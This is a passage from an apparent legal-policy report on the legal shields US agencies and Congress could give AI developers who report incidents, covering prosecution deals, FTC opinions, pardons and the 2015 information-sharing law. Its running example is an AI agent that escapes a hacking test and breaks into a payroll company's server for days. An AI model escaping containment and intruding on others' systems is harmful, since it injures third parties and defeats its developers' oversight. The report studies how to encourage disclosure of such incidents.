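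In November 2007 Kauffman dismissed the indictment. He treated the agreement as a contract but gave the defendants extra protection because they had given up constitutional rights in return for the promise. He resolved any ambiguity against the government and required prosecutors to prove a material breach, and he found that they had not proved any breach. The Justice Department (2007) announced that it would not appeal and noted that Stolt-Nielsen was the only company the Division had ever tried to remove from the programme.

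The promise held, but the company spent more than four and a half years under threat after the Division's first notice. The Division's restraint with other companies suggests that a prosecutor who depends on future confessions will rarely revoke a deal. An agency regulating AI might have less reason for restraint, because its programme would be new and only a handful of developers train the most capable models.

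The dispute over the date of discovery could easily recur. In the payroll example from the previous section, the developer's staff noticed the intruding agent on the third day. If a monitoring system had raised an alert on the first day that nobody read, a prosecutor might argue that the developer had discovered the break-in two days before it acted. A shield that depends on prompt action "upon discovery" must define discovery, or the developer will be relying on a judge to define it after an indictment.

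### Which offices a deal binds

The Antitrust Division promised not to prosecute Stolt-Nielsen's employees. The promise did not cover the rest of the Justice Department, which includes 93 US attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors for each region) and several other divisions with an interest in corporate crime.

Appeals courts disagree about which offices are bound when a plea agreement doesn't clearly say. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *United States v. Annabi* (1985) that a plea agreement binds only the office that signed it unless the agreement shows a broader intention. The Third Circuit held in *United States v. Gebbie* (2002) that when a US attorney makes a plea deal on behalf of "the United States", it also binds other US attorneys for the same crimes.

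A promise from one federal prosecutor's office may not bind another. In 2007, federal prosecutors in Florida agreed with Jeffrey Epstein that the United States would not charge his potential co-conspirators. Federal prosecutors in New York charged his associate Ghislaine Maxwell anyway in 2020. The Second Circuit held that the Florida agreement did not bind them, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in October 2025. A developer in San Francisco whose agent breaks into a server in New York would therefore want a signature from someone who can bind the whole Justice Department.

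Even if the attorney general signed the promise, the SEC and the Commerce Department could still bring their own civil cases. The FTC must usually offer a civil penalty case to the Justice Department first, but it can sue in its own name if the department does not act within 45 days.

### Limiting a later government by contract

The government can sign contracts that outlast the officials who made them. But courts are reluctant to read a contract as giving up the power to govern, and they require the contract to say so in unmistakable terms.

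The leading modern case is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy thrifts (savings banks) to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count much of the failed thrifts' shortfall as an asset when meeting capital requirements. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, which put several buyers below the legal minimum, and regulators seized some of them. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Four justices reasoned that the contracts did not need unmistakable terms because the buyers wanted only compensation for a risk the government had agreed to bear and were not trying to stop Congress from changing the law.

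*Winstar* is limited comfort for a developer. Under that decision, companies could claim money from the government, but the new law still applied to them. It's also hard to see what damages would mean when the loss is a penalty, since one part of the government would be refunding a fine that another part had collected.

A settlement is a more direct way to bind later officials. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Authority of the United States to Enter Settlements* (1999) that the attorney general may settle a case on terms that limit later officials' discretion if Congress gave the executive that discretion and no other statute forbids the limit. The attorney general may not give up powers that the Constitution grants directly to the president, such as the pardon power. The office also warned that the settlement power must not become a "dispensing power", the old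 claim of English kings that they could excuse favoured subjects from obeying a statute.

The line between an ordinary settlement and dispensation is blurry. Simon Brewer points out in the *Yale Law Journal* that a settlement promising not to enforce part of a statute effectively overturns that part without Congress. Settling one developer's liability for one incident looks ordinary, but an agreement that the anti-hacking statute will not apply to a developer's future agents looks like dispensation, even if it is called a settlement.

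### Whether the president can commit the FTC

Until this year, an FTC commissioner could ignore a White House promise about enforcement and keep the job. Congress had allowed the president to remove commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution vests all executive power in the president, and that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. The majority concluded that the president must be able to remove FTC commissioners at will. Justice Sotomayor's dissent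 predicted "chaos" as lower courts worked out which other officials had lost protection from removal. The president can now probably remove commissioners at dozens of similar agencies at will too.

The president still cannot sign an agreement on the FTC's behalf. Congress gave the agency's enforcement powers to the commissioners, who act by vote, and *Slaughter* did not transfer those powers to the White House. But the president can now replace commissioners who vote against the president's wishes. A developer that wants protection from FTC enforcement should therefore ask for a commission vote approving the deal, which has become much more likely if the president wants it.

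The next president will have the same power and could appoint commissioners who want to reopen the matter. *Slaughter* makes an FTC promise easier both to obtain and to undo. In the Rytr case, a new majority quickly reversed an old one, although that reversal favoured the company.

The Federal Reserve remains harder for the president to direct. On the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the institution's distinct history. The Federal Reserve supervises many of the banks that the November proposal was meant to reassure. The president cannot dismiss its governors simply for refusing to be lenient with a bank that reports an AI-driven attack.

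### The TikTok letters

In 2025 the Justice Department tried to make a promise of non-enforcement permanent. A 2024 law barred companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of the app's American operations. Charlie Savage reported that the civil fines run up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. On his first day in office, President Trump ordered the department not to enforce it for 75 days and told the attorney general to write to the companies that kept TikTok running.

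Ten companies received letters, according to Lawfare, a legal news site. The texts are in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), released under freedom-of-information law. On 30 January the acting attorney general told Apple, Google and others in writing that they had committed no violation and that the department would take no action for conduct through 5 April. Apple replied on 8 February and Google on 10 February. On 11 February Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to both companies that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for that period. By 13 February both had put TikTok back in their app stores. The timing suggests that the two companies wanted more than a promise that the department would not act.

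Trump then extended the pause to 19 June, and the companies ended up with noticeably different protection.

| Company | Conduct for which the released letters give up claims |
|---|---|
| Apple, Google | 19 January to 19 June 2025 |
| Amazon, Microsoft, T-Mobile | 19 January to 5 April 2025 |
| Digital Realty | Unclear: its letter gives up claims against "Amazon", apparently by mistake |
| Akamai, Fastly, LG, Oracle | None, only statements that they had committed no violation |

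Bondi argued that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the president's national security and foreign affairs duties, and that the law, "properly read", does not infringe his powers in those areas. She based the surrender of claims on her authority over federal litigation and over "settlements limiting the future exercise of executive branch discretion", which is almost word for word the title of the 1999 opinion.

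Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, attacked the first ground as a claim that presidents may set aside any commercial statute they find inconvenient for foreign policy. The law allowed one 90-day extension, tied to progress on a sale, so he saw no ambiguity for the attorney general to interpret. He also thought the surrender of claims would probably not bind a future administration. The 1999 opinion supports his doubts. It addressed the settlement of lawsuits and ruled out settlements plainly at odds with what Congress intended. In the TikTok letters, the government mentions no lawsuit and asks the companies for nothing in return.

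A later attorney general would have time to test whether the promise holds. In a letter to Trump published by Senator Markey's office (2025), three Democratic senators noted that the government has five years to act on a violation. It could therefore bring claims for conduct in January 2025 until January 2030, a year after the next president takes office. The senators put the companies' potential liability at up to $850 billion, or $5,000 for each of TikTok's 170 million American users.

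If the government sued, Apple and Google would rely on its surrender of claims, and all ten companies would cite the statement that they had committed no violation. That statement helps them because the 1973 chemical company case protects people whom officials misled about what the law allows. A court would still ask whether the companies' reliance was reasonable when the statute was clear and the Supreme Court had just upheld it. Judges would probably be very reluctant to impose ruinous fines on companies that had the attorney general's written assurance. But a new administration could investigate, sue and press for a settlement even if it never won $850 billion.

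Outsiders have found the policy hard to challenge while it is in effect. Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors filed *Tan v. Trump* in March 2026, asking the federal appeals court in Washington to order the attorney general to investigate violations. They argue that the law's wording makes investigation mandatory, a kind of limit on discretion that *Chaney* allows courts to enforce. The government argues that they sued too late and lack standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The case was still pending in November.

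An AI developer could ask for a stronger promise than Apple received, because it would be giving the government information in return, as Stolt-Nielsen did, and because the attorney general could settle a real dispute about a specific incident. A general letter stating that no developer faces liability for escaped agents would have most of the weaknesses of the TikTok letters.

### Permission in advance

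In August 2026, the White House set up a programme for private companies to hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security each supply an executive director, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

*Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) describes the terms of the presidential memorandum. A company signs a contract with one of the departments, the directors approve its operations, and the company acts under the government's "lawful authorities". It must also post at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules. The directors may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone.

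The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement agencies. If that exemption covers a contractor working under an agency's direction, an approved intrusion is not a crime, so a later attorney general could not prosecute it as they could under an enforcement shield. Nobody can give this approval to an AI agent that has already escaped. A developer might get approval before deliberately sending an agent into a criminal group's servers, but the programme would not cover an accidental break-in at a payroll company.

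Even here the companies' legal position is unsettled. Clarke and colleagues ask which statutes the two departments will rely on, whether participants will count as government agents, and how the programme will protect them from civil, criminal and regulatory liability. The memorandum gave the directors 60 days to write procedures covering such details. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Leonard Bailey (2026) expects that executives at companies large enough to make a difference will stay away while the legal risks remain ill-defined.

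## Choosing among the protections agencies can grant now

Federal officials can already grant developers several kinds of protection, from a published notice to a presidential pardon, without a new programme or an act of Congress. The firmest kinds cover past conduct, while protection for future conduct is much easier to lose. This is a problem for a developer that worries mainly about what its next model will do.

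### Enforcement policy statements

An agency can publish a general statement of how it will use its enforcement powers, as the Justice Department did in 2022 for good-faith security researchers. It does not have to ask for public comment first. The statement covers future conduct by anyone who meets its terms, but the agency can withdraw it with another notice.

In its memo of 7 December, the White House asks agencies for proposals that could lead to statements like this. Stan reports that agencies have 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, examine their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. In November the task force had recommended 12 months of flexibility for companies, but in Stan's account the memo gives the 12 months to agencies. A company that reports in January 2027 may therefore do so before any agency has offered it anything. The memo is also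 aimed at incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, so it might not cover a developer that must report an incident to California.

Agencies can easily withdraw such statements. In an extreme case, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, withdrew 67 guidance documents at once on 12 May 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the documents "should not be enforced" during a review, though the bureau might restore some of them later.

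### Staff no-action letters

A company can request a no-action letter about its own plans. At the SEC, the company's lawyers describe the plan in writing, and the staff may reply that on those facts they would not recommend enforcement to the commissioners. The commissioners have not voted, so they could still sue, though this is unlikely. The SEC publishes the letters, but a company can ask it to delay publication for up to 120 days. Other companies read the letters closely, but the staff's promise applies only to the company that asked.

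Some letters have an end date. In 2017 SEC staff told brokers that they could accept separate payments for investment research from clients subject to new European rules without being treated as investment advisers. The staff extended the letter once and let it expire in July 2023, after which brokers needed another arrangement. SEC staff also generally avoid deciding whether a particular event is material to investors, which is the question an AI developer would most want answered after an incident.

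The CFPB no longer has a policy for issuing these letters. The banking trade group ICBA (2022) reported that the bureau let its earlier policies on no-action letters and sandboxes (programmes for testing products with some regulatory relief) expire in September 2022, saying they did not advance innovation that helps consumers. The bureau issued a new policy in January 2025, which Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) lists among the documents withdrawn four months later. There is no sign of a replacement.

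The short-lived policy had conditions worth copying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the bureau would have made every application public and turned away those from its own former attorneys and from firms with recent violations of federal consumer finance law.

Few companies used the older programme, and its end disrupted some that did, including the lender Upstart, according to Banking Dive. Upstart uses AI to assess loan applicants, and in 2022 it wanted to add many new variables to its model. The bureau needed time to review them, so Upstart asked it to end the company's no-action letter rather than wait. A no-action letter protects a company only on the facts it described, and an AI developer may change those facts every few weeks.

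### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC offers a stronger form of advance advice under 16 CFR 1.1 to 1.4. To request it, a company identifies itself, describes what it proposes to do and gives all the material facts. The commissioners may answer if the question is new or substantial and no clear precedent exists, or if the public has a significant interest in the answer. The staff handle other requests.

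Advice from the FTC's commissioners protects a company much more than advice from its staff. The commissioners can revoke their own advice, but under section 1.3 (reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database), they will not proceed against a company for what it did in good-faith reliance on it. The company must have presented the facts fully and accurately, and it must stop the conduct promptly when the FTC tells it that the advice no longer holds. Staff advice carries no such promise, so the commissioners can rescind it and bring a case.

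If the FTC's commissioners approved a developer's plan for isolating test agents in March and revoked the approval in September, the developer would be protected from FTC enforcement over the tests it ran in between. Few protections now available give a company as much certainty about future conduct. The approval would not protect the developer if an agent escaped because the developer had built something different from what it described.

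Developers would struggle to get such an opinion now. Under its rules, the FTC ordinarily declines requests about conduct that it or another agency is already investigating, and it is investigating how OpenAI and Anthropic control their agents. The exclusion applies to the conduct, whoever makes the request, so the FTC could also turn away other developers with similar test plans. It also declines questions that it could answer only after extensive investigation or testing, which may include most questions about whether a test environment is secure.

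The FTC lists 387 staff advisory opinions, including letters on marking replicas with the word "copy" and on mercury disclosures for light bulbs. AI developers would be asking for something considerably harder. The FTC's *Requesting and Obtaining an Advisory Opinion* explains that the agency places both requests and opinions on the public record. A developer can request confidential treatment for sensitive details.

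### Consent orders and the end of the Rytr order

A consent order settles the claims in an FTC complaint, and in return the company accepts duties that often include outside assessments and regular reports. The order doesn't protect the company's future conduct, and it leaves the company in a worse position because breaking the order can bring fines. A developer with a clean record might prefer the FTC to close its investigation without an order, even though the agency's closing letters normally reserve the right to act later.

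An order offers little finality, as the Rytr case shows. On 16 December 2024, the outgoing Democratic majority approved an order banning Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews. The new leadership set it aside 53 weeks later, on 22 December 2025 (the date given by Alston & Bird).

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two remaining commissioners concluded that the complaint against Rytr did not describe a violation. The previous majority had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive people. The new majority replied that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, that its tool had honest uses, and that the complaint did not allege Rytr knew customers were using the reviews to break the law. The complaint also did not allege that anyone had published a false review. The commissioners repeated the objection about consumer injury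 that Ferguson had made in his dissent.

The commissioners acted after the White House told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC can reopen an order if facts or law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The commissioners held that reopening an order does not have to meet a "higher standard of public interest" than the original decision. Normally the FTC must notify the company and give it 30 days to answer, but Rytr waived that right.

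Rytr did not object, but a later FTC majority could use the same power to add duties. In 2023 the FTC proposed changing Facebook's 2020 privacy order to stop the company from profiting from data about minors, and Facebook's owner, Meta, went to court to block the change. A developer that signs a consent order should expect the claims in the complaint to stay settled, but it cannot count on its duties staying the same for 20 years.

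### How the Justice Department treats companies that report themselves

The Justice Department's policy grew out of a 2016 pilot programme for foreign bribery cases. On 10 March 2026 the department extended it to all corporate crime except antitrust offences, which have their own leniency programme. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, prosecutors "will decline to prosecute" a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The department calls this a declination, which is a form of forbearance.

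In the payroll example, the developer would first have to report to a part of the Justice Department that handles criminal cases. Paul, Weiss notes that reporting only to a regulator, a state or a civil enforcement agency generally does not count. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) adds that prosecutors may make an exception for good-faith reports to other authorities, but a company can't rely on that.

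Under this rule, a developer could report promptly and candidly through the early-warning system that Emil Michael, a defence official, is building for the White House, and still not qualify for a declination. The government could easily fix this by having the system copy reports to prosecutors, or the Justice Department could announce that it will treat such reports as disclosures to itself.

The report must also be voluntary. Under the 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, on which the current policy builds, a report was voluntary only if the department did not already know of the misconduct, the company had no existing duty to report it to the department, and the company came forward before there was an imminent threat of exposure or a government investigation. By that wording, a duty to report to California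 would not disqualify a developer. But a developer might be disqualified if a payroll company called the FBI first, because the FBI is part of the Justice Department.

The aviation company AAR missed out on full credit in this way. It reported its own bribery without knowing that prosecutors had already heard about it from another source. Foreign media had also covered the story. Andrews and colleagues recount that prosecutors did not treat the report as voluntary, but cut the penalty by 45 per cent in recognition of AAR's early report, cooperation and reforms. OpenAI and Anthropic would face a similar problem if they now reported incidents that the FTC is already investigating.

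The policy sets no fixed general deadline, but a company must report within a "reasonably prompt time" and prove that it did. In 2023 a department official said that prosecutors had accepted most reports made within about six months. They decided that the chemicals company Albemarle had reported too late, about nine months after it obtained evidence of misconduct. The limit is firmer when an employee reports misconduct internally. Paul, Weiss explains that the company must then report to the department as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days. If it does, it can still qualify even if the employee reported to the department first.

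Six months may be reasonable for a bribery investigation spread over several countries, but it is far too long for an AI incident if other companies need a warning about the same flaw. A developer could satisfy prosecutors and still miss California's 15-day deadline by months, so a deal that protects developers who report incidents would need its own, much shorter deadline.

To cooperate fully, the company must not only report the incident but also hand over all relevant facts except those protected by legal privilege, which it does not have to waive. It must identify everyone involved, whatever their rank, preserve documents, make staff available for interviews and point prosecutors to evidence held by others. In the payroll example, the developer would have to name the engineers who ran the test and any manager who chose to leave the agent running.

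To fix the problem, a company must find the root cause, improve its compliance programme, discipline those responsible and keep proper records, including messages on chat apps. It must also give up its gains from the crime and compensate victims, but it pays no criminal fine. The developer probably earned nothing from the escaped agent, so it might owe little beyond the payroll company's $60,000 in investigation costs. The department publishes every declination, so the developer could not keep the incident secret.

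Aggravating circumstances include serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm and a criminal record. Under the 2026 policy, any criminal convictions or settlements from the past five years count, as do older ones if the misconduct was similar. A developer with several earlier escapes but no criminal case would not count as a repeat offender, though prosecutors might call the problem widespread. Prosecutors can still decline to prosecute after weighing these circumstances against the company's disclosure, cooperation and repairs.

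A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but narrowly misses a declination normally gets a non-prosecution agreement, according to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*. The agreement lasts less than three years and doesn't require an outside compliance monitor. Prosecutors set the fine 50 to 75 per cent below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines, so if the range starts at $4 million, the company would pay between $1 million and $2 million. In other cases, prosecutors choose the outcome.

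Companies have good reasons to hesitate before disclosing. The government may never find out, and a company that gets caught can still get a reduced penalty by cooperating. Andrews and colleagues also point to legal fees, publicity and lawsuits that may follow a disclosure. AI developers have another reason to hesitate. A developer that learned of an escape only after it was over would be naming its engineers to prosecutors in exchange for protection from a charge it was unlikely to face.

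The policy's terms also change quickly. In May 2025 the department promised a flat 75 per cent discount on fines for companies that narrowly failed to qualify for a declination, and it narrowed its definition of a repeat offender. Ten months later it replaced the flat discount with a range and widened the definition. A company cannot enforce the policy in court, and declination letters commonly let prosecutors reopen the matter if new facts change their assessment.

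### Non-prosecution and deferred prosecution agreements

Non-prosecution and deferred prosecution agreements bind more firmly than a declination because both prosecutors and the company sign them. The company usually admits a written statement of facts, pays a penalty, promises to cooperate and reform, and agrees to extend the time limit for charges. Prosecutors file no charge under a non-prosecution agreement, but under a deferred prosecution agreement they file one and ask a judge to pause the case. Appeals courts have left judges little room to refuse that request simply because they dislike the agreement's terms.

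Prosecutors do not pursue the covered crimes if the company keeps its promises until the term ends. Otherwise, they can prosecute and use the company's admissions as evidence. The agreements usually let prosecutors decide whether the company has broken its promises, as they decided Boeing had in 2024.

These agreements cover only the past conduct they describe, and a new crime during the term usually counts as a breach. A developer that signed one over the payroll break-in would face more risk in its next hacking test, because a second escape could revive the charge from the first. It would want a clause under which an accidental escape is not a breach if reported on time.

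### Witness immunity and corporate pardons

Suppose an engineer at the developer refuses to testify to a grand jury about whether managers left the agent running. Under 18 U.S.C. 6002 and 6003, prosecutors can ask a court to order the testimony if a senior Justice Department official approves. The engineer must then answer but gets use immunity, which doesn't cover lying or disobeying the order. If prosecutors later charge the engineer with the break-in, they must prove that their evidence came from sources independent of the testimony.

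That burden can be heavy. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under such an order and was later convicted. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses against him, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

A company cannot get this protection for itself. It has no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so prosecutors can subpoena its records without offering anything in return. They can also use the engineer's protected testimony against the company. A pilot programme described in the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement* offers non-prosecution agreements to individuals who report certain corporate crimes in which they took part. An enforcement shield that protects only the company may therefore leave its engineers with a reason to go to prosecutors first.

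A presidential pardon gives a company much firmer protection. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned HDR Global Trading, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, two months after a court had fined it $100 million for breaking anti-money-laundering law. It was probably the first pardon of a company.

A president can pardon a federal crime before anyone brings a charge, but not before the crime happens. A later president cannot revoke a pardon once the recipient has accepted it. The president can attach conditions, so a pardon could in theory require a developer to report incidents for several years. A pardon would not stop state prosecutors, private lawsuits or an FTC order, and it is unsettled how far a pardon covers civil penalties owed to the government. Developers that expected pardons regardless of their conduct would have less reason to report anything.

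### Matching the protection to the situation

| Protection | Who grants it | What it covers | Future conduct? | Public? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | An agency | Anyone who fits its terms | Yes, while it stands | Yes | The agency withdraws it |
| No-action letter | Agency staff | One company's stated facts | Yes, on those facts | Usually, sometimes after a delay | It expires, staff withdraw it or commissioners act anyway |
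| FTC advisory opinion | FTC commissioners; staff give a weaker version | One company's proposed conduct | Yes | Yes | The FTC revokes it, but earlier good-faith reliance on commissioners' advice stays safe |
| FTC consent order | FTC commissioners, with the company's consent | Claims in the complaint | No, and it adds duties | Yes | It expires, or the FTC reopens it |
| Declination | Justice Department | The crime the company reported | No | Yes | Prosecutors reopen the case |
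| Non-prosecution or deferred prosecution agreement | Justice Department; a judge pauses a deferred case | Crimes the agreement describes | No | Usually | The term ends, or a breach allows prosecution |
| Witness immunity | A court, at prosecutors' request | One person's testimony | No | Not always | It lasts, except for lying or disobeying the order |
| Pardon | The president | Past federal crimes | No | Usually | Nobody can revoke it after acceptance, unless the recipient breaks a condition |

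For a past incident, a developer should seek a signed agreement that names the incident. If managers knew about the break-in while it continued, a non-prosecution agreement may be worth its fine, because courts will hold prosecutors to the agreement once the company has done what it promised. A declination costs less, but prosecutors can more easily reopen the case. If nobody knew, prosecution is unlikely and the developer should concentrate on the FTC. It would be better off if the FTC closed the investigation without an order than if it accepted a consent order.

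For a planned test, an advisory opinion from the FTC's commissioners offers the best protection, if the developer can get one. Otherwise, an agency could publish a specification for secure test environments, and developers that followed it would have a defence based on official advice. Neither step would authorise an agent to enter someone else's computer, which requires the owner's permission. Good records would also help, and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. Giving the government a model to test before release is no substitute for these protections, since Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* found it unclear what developers would get in return.

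An agency that wants a continuing reporting relationship with developers needs to combine a policy statement with a separate agreement for each incident. The agency can use the policy statement to tell every developer how to report and what treatment to expect, but it can withdraw the statement at any time. After each report, an official with authority over the claim should therefore sign a short agreement covering that incident. If the agency later withdrew the policy, the developer would lose protection for its next incident but could still rely on the agreements already signed.

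## Deciding whether Congress must act

A federal agency can publish a reporting policy and sign an agreement after each incident without new legislation. But it cannot bar private lawsuits, displace state law on its own authority, bind other agencies or stop a later administration from changing the policy. Congress would have to pass a statute to give developers any of those protections.

Protection from private lawsuits most clearly requires Congress, because an agency cannot take away a right to sue that Congress has granted. Only valid federal law, such as a statute or an agency rule made under one, can override state law. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the department still has to persuade a judge that each law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

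The need for a statute is less absolute when the aim is to bind other agencies and later governments. Since *Slaughter*, a president can press most agencies to make the same promise, but the next president can press them to withdraw it. A statute can bind every agency at once, and repealing it takes a vote of both houses. Even after a repeal, prosecutors probably could not charge a company for conduct that was immune at the time, because the Constitution forbids retroactive punishment. A statute with an end date can still expire, as the main federal law on sharing cybersecurity information has done twice.

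### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government and one another about hacking threats. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical facts such as the address of a malicious website or the method an intruder used to defeat a security control, and "defensive measures", such as software that blocks the intruder. An AI developer could share the technique its agent used to escape. But the Act would probably not cover an account of what managers knew and when, which is the information an enforcer would care about most.

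The liability protection is an immunity in the strict sense. Under *Protection from liability* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, a court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company for monitoring information systems or sharing or receiving indicators, if the company followed the Act. The immunity does not cover operating defensive measures, according to the law firm advisory *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (WilmerHale, 2025). In the payroll example, nobody could sue the developer for sharing the details of its agent's technique, but the payroll company could still sue over the break-in.

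The immunity also depends on where the company sends the information. Under the U.S. Code, electronic reports to the government must go through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The exceptions are follow-up messages about an earlier report and messages from a regulated company to its own regulator. The president can choose another department to run an additional process, but not the Department of Defense. If Emil Michael runs the White House's early-warning system from inside that department, the Act's immunity would probably not apply to reports that developers email to the system.

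The Act's antitrust exemption lets companies exchange indicators, or help one another prevent and investigate attacks, without breaking competition law. For example, OpenAI could warn Google about a flaw in isolation software they both use. The exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanging competitive plans. It would not protect an agreement between OpenAI and Google to hold back their next models.

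The Act also bars federal and state authorities from using shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement actions. But a developer accused of an unfair or deceptive practice is accused of something unlawful, so the FTC's lawyers could argue that the restriction does not protect the developer.

The other gap is that prosecutors may use shared indicators to pursue several kinds of crime, including offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress presumably wanted them to catch the hackers that companies report. But when a company's own AI agent did the hacking, reporting it could help prosecutors build a case against the company.

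Some of the lesser protections would still be useful to a developer. Shared indicators are exempt from public-records requests, and sharing them does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Under *Construction and preemption*, another part of the U.S. Code, the Act overrides state laws that restrict or expressly regulate the sharing itself. It does not relieve a company of any other duty to report, and the government can still use the same facts if it lawfully obtains them another way, such as from the documents that OpenAI must give the FTC.

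### When the 2015 law has been in force

Some accounts of the Act describe it as expired and others as extended, depending on when they were written. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (DWT, 2026), another law firm's note, gives the dates of the 2025 and early 2026 changes.

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
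| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed for several days during a partial shutdown |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force, at first until 30 September, then under a further extension |

A stopgap funding law temporarily extended the cyber information-sharing law again, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. EconoTimes identifies the funding law as Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September.

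Lawyers describe the February renewal differently. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Wiley Connect, 2026) calls it retroactive to 30 September 2025, while Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that Congress simply changed the end date in the statute. Both can be right, because with a new end date the Act reads as though it had run without a break since 2015. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Gary Peters had introduced a separate bill that expressly covered the 2025 gap, which suggests that he did not want to leave the point to inference. A company that shared information in October 2025 has a good but not certain argument that the Act protects it.

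The Act will not protect information shared after 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. A savings clause preserves the protection for information that companies shared while the Act was in force. Any law that protects developers in exchange for incident reports would need a similar clause, because otherwise their old reports could be used against them once the law expired.

In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to renew the information sharing law for 10 years. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill includes a 10-year extension but the Senate version does not. The administration's senior cyber officials also want a straightforward extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked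 a long renewal. He wants Congress to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with sharing threat data. Roll Call reported in October that the decision might be left to the next Congress.

### Whether legal protection brought in information

Few companies use the government's main channel under the Act, a free Department of Homeland Security service called Automated Indicator Sharing that passes indicators between computer systems. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025) reports that the number of participants peaked at 304 in 2020 and had fallen to 105 by 2024. Participants from outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87.

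The volume of information varied much more. Participants shared about 9.9 million indicators and defensive measures in 2021, 810,000 in 2022 and 10.3 million in 2024. The 2022 drop came after a single federal contributor left. The recovery came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 per cent of the items in the public collection that year.

The Act's protections were in force throughout those years, so a loss of legal protection cannot explain the decline. The inspector general faulted the department for not doing enough to recruit participants. Companies may not have stopped sharing altogether, because they can also trade indicators directly or through industry groups. Only ten of the 135 participants the inspector general approached gave feedback, though those ten found the service useful.

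Companies' behavior when the Act lapses is better evidence of how much the protection matters. The Congressional Research Service warned in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) that without it companies might share less and the market for some security services might collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" during a year of lapses and short extensions, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. This suggests that established partners will keep sharing through a short gap, but it is weak evidence about AI developers, which are not yet in the habit of sharing and would be reporting their own failures rather than attacks by others.

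Congress may also need to update the definitions in the Act, which does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks the current wording could arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone queries a model many times to copy its abilities.

### How the 2022 law protects a mandatory report

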